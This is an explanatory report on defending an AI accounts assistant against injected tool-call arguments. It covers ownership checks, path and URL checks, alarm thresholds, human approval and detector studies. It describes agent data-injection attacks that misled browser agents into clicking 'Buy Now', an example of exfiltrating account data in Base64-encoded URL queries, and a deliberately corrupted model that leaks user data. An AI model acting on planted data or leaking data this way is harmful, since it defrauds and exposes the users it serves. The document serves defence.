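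Louck and colleagues describe Verifiable Intent as a source of proof for settling disputes that cannot prevent a bad payment. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, writes that card issuers can also examine the Verifiable Intent record when they authorise a payment. This check could stop payments that break the user's limits. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common standards, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

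For now, these systems offer little help with the accounts assistant's main risk. The first version of AP2 supports cards, and bank transfers are planned for later. When an agent pays by card, the merchant's payment company determines where the money goes, so the agent never handles the merchant's account number, whereas it has to supply that number for a bank transfer. AP2's examples give a payee's identifier, name and website, but no bank account. If a mandate for a bank transfer also omitted the account, a payment in Harlow Print's name to a thief's account would satisfy it. The firm would still need its own payment history or the bank's name check to detect the wrong account.

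## Checking record numbers, file paths and web addresses

A changed bank account stands out because the firm pays the same forty accounts over and over. Most record numbers don't repeat like this. For example, an online shop's support agent might look up orders with a tool called `get_order`. Each order comes up only once or twice, so almost every legitimate call has a new value. Order 58213 looks just like order 58231, even if they belong to different customers. Such numbers are called opaque identifiers, because you can tell little or nothing about the record from the number. Long random keys are the extreme case because, unlike order numbers, they don't have even a rough place in a sequence that a profile could check.

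For opaque identifiers, shape checks catch little more than typing errors. To learn anything else, the gateway has to look up the record.

| Question | Where the gateway finds the answer | What a "no" may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record exist? | The shop's database | The agent invented or miscopied the number |
| Does it belong to this customer? | The customer's own list of orders | The agent is about to open a stranger's order |
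| Did the number come from the customer or a trusted tool result? | The log of the current run | The number came from planted text |

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates the first question with a fictional AI travel agent. An attacker convinces the model that a payment has gone through, and the model gives the booking tool a transaction number in the right format. No such payment exists, but the tool issues the ticket without looking it up. Amit recommends that the booking server check the payments database itself. It should also check the amount and whether an earlier booking used the same payment, because a number from an old purchase would be in the database too.

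The third question is a simple form of provenance tracking. To answer it, the gateway should search only the fields that the tool fills in itself, such as `order_id`. The same tool result may include a delivery note, but whoever placed the order could have written anything in it.

### Opening someone else's record

The second question concerns a flaw that web developers knew about before agents existed. Suppose a shop's website shows a customer their order at an address ending in 58213. If the customer changes the number to 58231 and sees a stranger's order, the site has broken object level authorization (BOLA). It checked who was logged in, but not whether that person may see that record. According to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, BOLA is common because servers often don't fully track what a client is doing and rely on the identifiers it sends.

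OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of security risks, has ranked BOLA as the top risk to APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other) since its first API list in 2019. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks a closely related weakness only 24th, up from 30th, but that list covers all kinds of software.

In *AuthProbe*, Barach (2026) calls a malicious request of this kind "byte-for-byte indistinguishable" from a legitimate one. In 2025, for example, two researchers used the password 123456 to log in to a forgotten test account on McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. They found that they could open other applicants' chats by counting down from an applicant number, and every number they tried had a normal format. The flaw exposed around 64 million records, though the vendor says the researchers viewed only a handful.

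CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, written with other American and Australian agencies, distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks length, characters and range, from logical validation, which checks whether a value makes sense and whether the user has permission. Checking a parameter's format is therefore syntactic validation, while checking ownership is logical validation. The agencies also recommend random identifiers because they are hard to guess, but warn against relying on them for security. An attacker who has seen a random order number in a forwarded email doesn't need to guess it.

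Barach's scanner tests for BOLA by assuming that a user owns, and may open, any record that appears when they list their own records. The shop's gateway could apply the same rule by fetching the customer's order list and holding any `get_order` call for a number that isn't on it. This would cause some false alarms, for instance when a customer is allowed to open a relative's order but the list leaves it out.

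### Knowing whom the agent acts for

An ownership check also requires the user's identity, which is harder to establish when an agent makes the call. On an ordinary website, the login session identifies the user with each request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that MCP servers often receive the caller's identity only indirectly, through the model. Many servers therefore ask for permission once and reuse it for later calls, which may come from someone else.

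Aikido (2026), a security company, found that Agno, a framework for building agents, accepted whatever user ID the caller supplied in several kinds of request, so a logged-in user could reach other people's data by giving their ID. The fix takes the ID from the login token instead. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that several tools in Grackle, another agent system, left out the ownership check that similar tools performed. An agent influenced by planted text could then change records belonging to other tasks, and nothing behind the tools would stop it because they passed on every request with a full-access key.

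A gateway should therefore never take the user's identity from an argument that the model wrote. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that also doesn't trust the agent's software to identify the user. Each user signs their messages with a personal key, and the gateway treats the sender of the latest verified message as the current user.

### Real identifiers that point to the wrong thing

An identifier can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe planted text that imitates data supplied by the agent's own software, such as the sender of an email or the identifier of a button. The text gives the agent no instructions, and the agent carries on with the user's task using false information.

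The clearest example is an attack on browser agents. The agent's software labels each element of a web page with an identifier, and the model clicks a button by naming its identifier in a tool call. In the attack, a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review misleads the model about which identifier belongs to which button. The model tries to open more reviews but clicks "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on three agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

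The injected argument here is a real identifier in the normal format. It belongs to the page the user asked about, and the page-reading tool supplied it. The call is wrong only because of what the identifier points to. A gateway can deal with this by looking up the element before the click and recording its label as if it were another argument. A profile of review summaries would then contain many clicks on "Next page" and none on "Buy Now". The label would also help users when they are asked to confirm a click, since Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation without naming the element.

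In tests on single web pages, the attack fooled Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 33.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini every time. On data in JSON format, it fooled six models between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues also ran 108 attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent in simulated workplaces, with and without defences.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
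| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent (rules on tool calls) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict (tracks where data came from) | 0% | 36.5% |

Planted instructions succeeded against the same undefended agent only 0.2% of the time, but this resistance gave it little protection against false data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which filters incoming text, flagged none of the 108 attacks. Progent, the defence most like a gateway with parameter profiles, stopped attacks when its rules covered the altered argument.

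Random identifiers worked better for clicks than the table suggests. On web pages, they cut the attack's success rate to zero unless the attacker knew the right identifier, and OpenAI's Atlas browser, which already used them, resisted it. They did not help when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up transactions that included a fake one. An accounts assistant could get a wrong `amount` this way, and the total might look ordinary.

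All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, that Choi knew of no fix, and that nobody had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

### File paths

A file path reveals more than a record number, because the folders usually say something about what the file contains. Suppose the firm gives its accounts assistant a `read_file` tool for opening saved invoices. The gateway first has to normalise each path, since one file can have many spellings. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so these paths lead to the same file:

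```
/srv/accounts/invoices/../../hr/salaries.xlsx
/srv/hr/salaries.xlsx
```

A check that looked only at the beginning of the first path would treat the file as one of the invoices. This kind of mistake, known as path traversal, ranks sixth on MITRE's list. The gateway should also resolve symbolic links, which are shortcuts from one folder to another. CISA advises that the access check and the rest of the application normalise values in the same way. Otherwise, the gateway may approve one file while the tool opens another.

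After normalising, the gateway can compare the path with past calls:

| Check | Past calls | `/srv/accounts/invoices/2026/harlow-20418.pdf` | `/srv/hr/salaries.xlsx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | `/srv/accounts/invoices` | Inside | Outside |
| Depth | 4 folders | 4 | 2 |
| File type | PDF | PDF | Spreadsheet |

The directory check matters most, and the firm can write it on the first day because it doesn't depend on past calls. It must compare whole folder names, or `/srv/accounts-archive` will count as part of `/srv/accounts`. Path depth and file type are weaker evidence, but they can reveal an odd file inside a permitted folder, such as a password file among the invoices. None of these checks distinguishes one supplier's invoice from another's, so the gateway also has to treat the number in the file name as an identifier and look it up.

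*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn path rules automatically. It groups similar inputs from past runs, and a language model condenses each group into patterns. With 60 training runs for each of two applications, it caught 18 of 20 bad runs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 good ones. With only 20 bad runs tested, the true miss rate could be about 28%. Some of the bad runs were also easy to catch. Two published examples contain email addresses so malformed that a schema would reject them.

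The learned patterns also need a person to read them. Patterns from only ten runs accepted practically any text. Even the system's published example of a finished rule is much looser than its description:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

Abaev and colleagues say this rule limits the agent to text files in two folders, `Cars` and `AI`. But the vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last alternative accepts any text without spaces, so the rule also permits `.txt` files in other folders. None of the eight false alarms came from the input patterns, which is less impressive if some of those patterns accept nearly everything.

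### Web addresses

A web address can leak data even if the agent only reads the page. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, opening a link sends the full address to the site, which usually logs it. If planted text gets the agent to put private data in the address, the site's owner can read the data in the log.

Whole web addresses vary too much for an allowlist of past values, but their parts are more regular. In `https://shop.harlowprint.example/search?q=paper+prices&page=2`, the domain is `shop.harlowprint.example`, the path is `/search`, and the query string is everything after the question mark. The gateway can check the domain much as it checks the domain of an email address. It can keep path patterns for each site, such as `/invoices/` followed by a number. It can also profile the query string's parameter names, length and randomness.

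The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, the average information per character in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. In `q=paper+prices&page=2`, the letter `p` makes up 4 of the 21 characters and contributes 0.46 bits. The 13 distinct characters total 3.50 bits. The table compares this string with a longer search and a string that carries data.

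| Query string | Length | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|
| `q=paper+prices&page=2` | 21 | 3.50 bits |
| `q=recycled+paper+suppliers+near+london&page=12` | 46 | 4.06 bits |
| `q=SGFybG93IFByaW50IEx0ZCw0MDcxODgyNSwxMTg0LjUw` | 46 | 4.74 bits |

The third string contains Harlow Print's name, account number and latest payment in Base64url, a standard encoding for putting data in web addresses. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a deliberately corrupted model that uses the same encoding to send out a user's details in what looks like an ordinary search request.

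Nearly half of the difference between the first and third strings comes from their lengths. A string of *n* characters can't have more than log₂ *n* bits per character, which is 4.39 for 21 characters and 5.52 for 46. The gateway should therefore compare entropy only between strings of similar length. At equal length, the gap is 0.68 bits, so a single threshold for all sites would probably work badly. Many harmless links, such as private download links, also contain long random codes. A profile for each site handles these better, because a random code is normal on a supplier's download page but odd in a search box.

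Short secrets are harder to spot because an eight-digit account number, for example, is no longer or more random than many order numbers. The gateway can compare the numbers in a web address with the account numbers it has on file, even if it stores them only as hashes. An attacker could also spread data over several requests, so the gateway should track how much text the agent sends to each unfamiliar site during a run.

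A list of permitted domains avoids much of this work. OpenAI considers such lists inadequate for ChatGPT, because people visit too many sites and because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. The first objection is weaker for an accounts assistant, which might need only a tax office's website and a few suppliers' portals. The gateway has to check the new address in each redirect before the tool follows it.

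OpenAI checks whether the exact address is already public. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of the addresses it finds. An address in that index is unlikely to contain a particular user's data, so the agent can open it automatically. For other addresses, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says the warning can show the information that the agent would send.

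Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the method a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of data can still leak. It also suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. A small firm has no web crawler of its own, and an index of public pages would not include its suppliers' private portals, so a short list of domains is more practical for the accounts assistant.

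## Setting thresholds, handling flagged calls and keeping profiles current

A profile gives each call a score, and the firm has to decide what score is high enough for the gateway to stop the call. By default, the 2003 detector set this threshold 10% above the highest score in its training data. Operators could change the percentage, but they couldn't tell from it how many alarms to expect. Basing the threshold on the number of alarms people have time to check is more practical.

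### An alarm budget

The accounts assistant makes 3,000 payments and sends 2,000 emails a year, or about 96 calls a week. Suppose the office manager is willing to look at two flagged calls a week. The firm builds its profiles from nine months of calls and holds out the latest three months to set the threshold. It can't use the training calls for this because the profiles already contain all their values, so none would look new. The gateway scores the 1,250 held-out calls and sorts the scores. Two flagged calls a week for 13 weeks makes 26, so the threshold goes between the 26th and 27th highest scores. Someone should also read the 26 calls above the threshold, in case one of them is a real attack.

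The true number of alarms will differ somewhat, since a count of 26 is compatible with a long-run average of 17 to 38 a quarter. Very rare alarms are harder to predict, because a check that flags none of the 1,250 calls could still have a true rate of 0.24%, or 12 alarms a year.

The rules for new recipients and changed bank accounts hold about 32 emails and two payments a year, which leaves 70 of the 104 alarms in the budget. The firm could use 28 of those for emails to new people at known companies and the rest for unusual amounts.

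Alarms add up quickly when each check has its own threshold. If six independent checks each flag 1% of legitimate calls, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.0585

or about 5.9%. On 3,000 payments a year, that makes 176 false alarms instead of 30. To keep the total at 1%, each check could flag only 0.17%. Real checks overlap, because a new supplier brings a new name and a new account at once, so the total is usually lower than the formula gives. The firm should therefore count the alarms from all its checks together on the held-out calls.

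### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a larger company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 10 of which are attacked. Its detector flags 97% of attacked runs and 3.6% of legitimate ones, roughly the rates Sequeira and colleagues report for their benchmark.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 9.7 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 360 |

Only 2.6% of the alarms are real attacks. At half a minute each, reviewing every alarm takes about three hours a day.

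Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is therefore what limits a detector. In this example, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 2.6% to 2.7%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warned that a low enough rate may sometimes be impossible to reach.

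Narrow checks can keep false alarms low even when attacks are rare. Suppose one of the firm's 3,000 payments a year is an attack, a lower rate than in the larger company. The rule for changed bank accounts flags two honest payments a year, so if it also catches the attack, one in three of its alarms is real.

Another remedy is to check flagged calls a second time before anyone sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A slower classifier, which reasons about each flagged call, reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. That trade-off was reasonable for programmers, who make many calls an hour, but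 a firm with two changed accounts a year has little reason to accept it for payments.

Grouping similar flagged calls also saves time. In *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks*, Robertson, Vigna and colleagues turn each suspicious request into a signature and use it to group similar ones, so that an administrator can deal with them together. If a supplier changes its email domain, the gateway could likewise present a dozen flagged emails for a single decision.

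### Matching the response to the action

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that stopping every flagged call would be expensive and ignoring the alarms would make the detector useless. The gateway has several responses between these extremes, and the right one depends on how much harm the action could do and whether it is reversible.

| Response | Suits | In the accounts assistant |
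|---|---|---|
| Log it and let it run | Actions that do little harm | An odd subject line in an email to a known supplier |
| Delay it | Costly actions that can wait | An unusual amount that isn't due for a week |
| Ask the user | Actions the user can easily judge | A first email to a new company |
| Require a second approver | Costly actions that are hard to reverse | A payment to a supplier's new account |
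| Block it | Actions with no legitimate purpose | Opening a file outside the permitted folder |

Delaying a payment helps only if someone uses the time to check it, for example by finding the purchase order. If nobody has checked it by the deadline, the gateway should keep holding the payment.

A payment to a changed bank account needs a second approver because the employee who requested it may have read the same false email as the agent, and would then confirm the new account in good faith. The approver should phone the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, since a number in the email may belong to the thief.

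An agent can keep working after a call is blocked. Claude Code returns the blocked call to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person. This works less well for payments, because no alternative method makes it safe to pay the wrong account. The accounts assistant should leave the invoice unpaid and report it, and the gateway should hold any further payment to the same account during that run.

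Approvers sometimes need to correct a call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's platform for building agents. One is a simple confirmation, and the other returns control to a person, who can change the parameters before the action runs. With the second option, an approver could replace the thief's account number with the one on file and still pay Harlow Print on time.

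The gateway can use two thresholds to choose its response. Sequeira and colleagues let an action run if its estimated probability of being malicious is below 0.33, block it at 0.66 or above, and send the rest to further checks. They chose these thresholds by dividing the range into thirds. A firm could instead base the lower threshold on its alarm budget and set the upper one high enough that no held-out call reaches it.

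### What a confirmation should show

A person who sees only "Pay Harlow Print £1,184.50?" has no reason to refuse. A useful request shows which field has changed, its usual value and where the new value came from:

```
Payment to Harlow Print Ltd: £1,184.50 for INV-20418

Changed:      account number
Usual value:  40718825 (75 payments in the past year)
New value:    66120394 (never paid before)
Source:       email received on Tuesday, not in supplier records
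```

The gateway should write the explanation for a flagged call from its own records, because a misled agent would give a misleading one. The approval should cover only the exact arguments in that call. If the agent later changes any of them, such as the amount, the gateway has to ask again.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, and each volunteer saw one of four designs. Half the requests broke limits the user had set.

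| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the screen might show that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only totals to leave the firm. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the rules. The design did not help when the violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the screen showed the consequence.

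With only 20 people per design, the benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Giving people more information produced the larger drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%. None of the designs showed a field's usual value, so the study supports the sample request above only indirectly. Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Real reviewers would see far fewer attacks and might well be less alert.

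### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of how well people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company used these figures to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so people may do better when reviewing commands for their own projects. But ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many don't read each one closely.

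The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often and describe a whole task, which may make them easier to judge. This gives some support to a small alarm budget, because people seem to pay more attention when requests are rare and easy to understand.

However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which fewer requests did not make people stricter. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the requests for these seven. Those who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data received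 only 10.9 requests on average, but approved 66.8% of the ones that went beyond the task.

One reason may be that most of them postponed the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The two approval rates are not strictly comparable, because people with standing rules saw only the requests their rules sent to them. Some participants may also have wanted the extras, since nothing in the simulation cost them real money. Still, the firm shouldn't assume that people will consider a request carefully just because they rarely get one.

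Warnings have a similar problem, since most people miss the attack even when warned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The alert helped most when people could check the problem easily. It raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

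This is a reason for the firm to show the usual account number next to the new one, so that the approver doesn't have to search for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring, in which people who see a system's decision before forming their own tend to agree with it. For a large payment, the firm could therefore go further and have the approver enter the account number that the supplier gives over the phone before seeing the agent's. The gateway could then compare the two.

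*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming steps during a long task took 13.54% less time than confirming everything at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An assistant paying twelve invoices should ask the user about an unusual one when it reaches it, and carry on with the other eleven.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch off the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what a command would do. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. If one sender's emails suddenly trigger many alarms, the gateway should therefore stop processing that sender's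 mail instead of asking the office manager about each alarm.

### Tools with little history

Some tools run too rarely to have a useful profile. Websites have the same problem. *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data* (Robertson, Maggi and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical blog that receives 500,000 requests a day, of which 475,000 go to the page that shows articles and 100 to the page for changing a password. The rarely visited pages may also be the least secure, because developers test them less.

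Their solution is to borrow a profile from a similar parameter with more data. It works as follows:

1. For each parameter with plenty of data, the system stores its full profile and several poor ones, each trained on a small random sample of up to 64 values.
2. When a new parameter has only a few values, the system trains a poor profile on them.
3. It finds the most similar poor profile in its collection and uses the full profile that belongs to it.

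Comparing poor profiles with each other makes sense because they have the same gaps. The matches improved as the samples grew and levelled off between 32 and 64 values, which fits the rule of thumb of thirty calls for a separate profile.

Robertson and colleagues tested the method on 55 million requests to 220 online shops, with 100,000 attacks added. None of the shops had contributed to the collection. With one training value per parameter and no borrowing, the detector caught 67.5% of attacks and flagged about 5% of normal requests. With 64 values and borrowing, it caught over 91% and flagged less than 0.2%. These figures don't show how much the borrowing helped, because the number of training values changed too.

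The attacks were also of an older type, such as code inserted into a name field. A borrowed profile can specify that a new refund tool's `account_number` should have eight digits, but not which accounts belong to the firm's customers. The firm should borrow formats and lengths, and build the list of known values from its own records.

To decide when a profile has enough data of its own, Robertson and colleagues save its state at intervals and compare the versions. They consider it stable once the changes keep shrinking and fall below a set limit. The firm could do this with the median and spread of a supplier's invoices. For the rarest tools, it is simpler to have a person approve every call. If the assistant adds a new supplier five times a year, that means only five approvals, and a false supplier record could do a lot of damage.

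### Telling drift from attack

Profiles also go out of date. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues, in *Protecting a Moving Target*, visited 2,264 websites every hour from late January to mid-April 2009. In that time, 40.72% of the sites changed the number of forms on the page. A detector trained in January would have treated some normal April requests as attacks. Machine learning researchers call such a change in normal behaviour concept drift.

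A firm can spot drift by watching its alarm count. If it expects two alarms a week, nine or more in one week would happen by chance only about 0.02% of the time. The firm can then use the pattern of the alarms to help identify the cause.

| Cause | What changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Wording and length, across many tools from the same day | Compare with the model version in the log |
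| New tool version | Calls to one tool | Compare with the approved schema |
| New supplier | Name, account and prices together | Find the contract or purchase order |
| Supplier's new bank | One account number | Phone the supplier |
| Attack | Often one value, taken from outside content | Trace the source, then phone the supplier |

Maggi and colleagues use the website's pages to recognise legitimate changes. If a page now contains a form with a time zone field, the detector should treat that field as legitimate in requests. It then retrains only the affected models, which avoids collecting a new set of clean data. An agent's tool schemas can serve the same purpose, but only after the firm has approved them.

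The firm can prepare for a new model by running a few hundred past requests through it with the tools disconnected. If the new model writes emails twice as long, the firm retrains its profile of normal email length before switching. It should keep the lists of known recipients and accounts unchanged, because those don't depend on which model the firm uses. Relaxing every check during the switch would let through a real attack that arrived that week.

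A supplier's new bank and an injected account number can look identical in the log, so the firm has to ask the supplier.

### What may enter the profile

Adding every call that runs would be the easiest way to keep profiles current, but a single stolen payment would then add the thief's account to the list of known recipients.

The profile of amounts can shift more gradually. With the seven Harlow Print invoices used earlier, the log-scale check flags anything above about £5,200. If three padded invoices for £5,000 each passed and entered the profile, the limit would rise to about £27,000. The median and MAD are robust to a few extreme values, but they protect a small profile much less when bad values fall just inside the limit.

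A click on "approve" is not enough reason to add a value to the profile either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Automated reviewers can also misjudge consent. Anthropic found that its classifier had done so in most of the dangerous actions it let through, in some cases because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

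A safer rule for sensitive values has three parts:

- **Confirmation.** A second person checks the value with a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the supplier's phone number on file.
- **Waiting period.** The value stays provisional for 60 days after the first payment. A supplier whose money went elsewhere will probably have complained by then.
- **Expiry.** A value that nobody has used for a year counts as new again.

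The waiting period would account for most of the confirmations. A supplier that receives 75 payments a year gets about 12 in 60 days, so two changed accounts would add about 25 confirmations a year. If each of the 32 new email contacts received three more messages while still provisional, that would add another 96. With the original 34, the total would be about 155 a year, or three a week, which exceeds the budget of two.

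The firm can reduce this by letting later calls with a provisional value run without confirmation, up to a limit. With a cap of £5,000 per account and invoices of about £950, a changed account would need a fresh confirmation after every five payments, or about two confirmations in the waiting period. Emails to a provisional contact could go out without confirmation unless they had attachments. The total would then be about 38 a year plus any emails with attachments, but a thief whose account passed the first confirmation could collect up to £5,000 before anyone checked again.

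Expiry adds little work. If five of the forty suppliers invoice less than once a year, the firm confirms five more payments. It should apply the same expiry limit to standing permissions, which tend to accumulate. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

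If the firm later discovers a bad payment, it should delete the value and rebuild every profile that used it. The firm can do this from the call log if it keeps the log for longer than fraud usually takes to discover.

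## How well these checks work and which injected values they miss

No published study appears to have tested parameter profiles by themselves. Agent-Sentry comes close, but it combines a list of known values with a classifier and a language model, and the list settled only 0.8% of decisions in the main version. Sequeira and colleagues tested it on injections from two older benchmarks, which are typically instructions to take an extra action, such as changing a password. The detection rate of about 97% is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a changed account number in a payment the user wanted. Other studies of tool calls give less direct evidence.

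### Detecting attacks in finished sessions

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on RAS-Eval, a collection of agent sessions covering 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. The collection has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the tools' inputs, their outputs or both.

The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

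With only metadata about each call, the AUROC was 0.64. Zavrak then converted the text of the arguments and responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This raised the AUROC to 0.89–0.92 with neural networks and to 0.975 with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. At that rate, an agent with 2,000 normal sessions a year would trigger about 142 false alarms.

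The low score for metadata is not evidence against parameter profiles, because the metadata contained almost nothing that a profile uses. It consisted of the tool's name, the length of the response and a single hash of all the arguments. Payments of £1,184.50 and £1,184.51 get unrelated hashes, so a detector can't tell from the hash whether an amount is large, an address is new or an account belongs to the payee.

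The study does show how easily a test can flatter a detector. Zavrak compared two ways of dividing the sessions into training and test data, using the same neural network each time:

| Information used | AUROC with random division | AUROC with separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A random split puts sessions for the same task in both the training and the test data. The detector can then learn which tools go with which task instead of how to recognise attacks. Keeping each task in only one of the two sets removes this advantage, which was 26 points for metadata and 10 for text.

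The scores for text-based detection may be too high even on separate tasks. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while every attacked session came from one, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify GLM-4-Flash among the normal sessions, but this doesn't rule out clues in the text. There were too few normal sessions from GLM-4-Flash to repeat the test with that model alone.

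These detectors also learn from labelled attacks, which a small firm doesn't have. With labels for only 10% of the sessions, one of the neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.94. A parameter profile needs only normal calls and can check a call before it runs, whereas Zavrak's detectors classify a session after it has finished, when the money may already have been sent.

The most relevant result for parameter poisoning is a breakdown by type of attack, from one run of one of the neural networks:

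| What the attacker changed | Sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 527 | 86.9% |
| Outputs only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Inputs only | 57 | 36.8% |

The detector found only 21 of the 57 sessions in which the attacker changed just the inputs. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 25% to 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other two rates. Zavrak argues that the detector misses these sessions because replacing one value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding of the whole set of arguments.

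A profile scores each argument separately, so it might do better on some of these sessions. A file path outside the usual folders would stand out. The profile would probably miss an identifier for the wrong research paper, another of Zavrak's examples, because most legitimate calls to such a tool contain a new identifier.

All the detectors did worse on a second collection, ATBench. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a method that caught 61% of attacked sessions and flagged 21% of normal ones. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. ATBench would also be hard to profile because its 999 sessions involve 2,084 different tools, so most tools have hardly any history. An accounts assistant that uses three tools thousands of times a year would be much easier to profile.

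### Rules learned from normal runs

TraceAegis is closer to a parameter profile because it learns only from normal runs. Liu and colleagues had a language model write the rules for their simulated clinic and purchasing department, and a model then checked new runs against those rules. The table gives the results with the DeepSeek-V3 model.

| | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.965 | 0.932 |
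| Malicious runs with an unfamiliar sequence of calls | 141 of 150 found | 150 of 150 found |
| Runs with a familiar sequence but mismatched contents | 148 of 150 found | 130 of 150 found |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing, apparently swapping the two.)

Liu and colleagues don't report false alarm rates for these results, but their other scores are consistent with a test that used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. If so, the detector flagged about 3% of normal runs at the clinic and 7% in purchasing. These rates are high for a firm willing to review two alarms a week.

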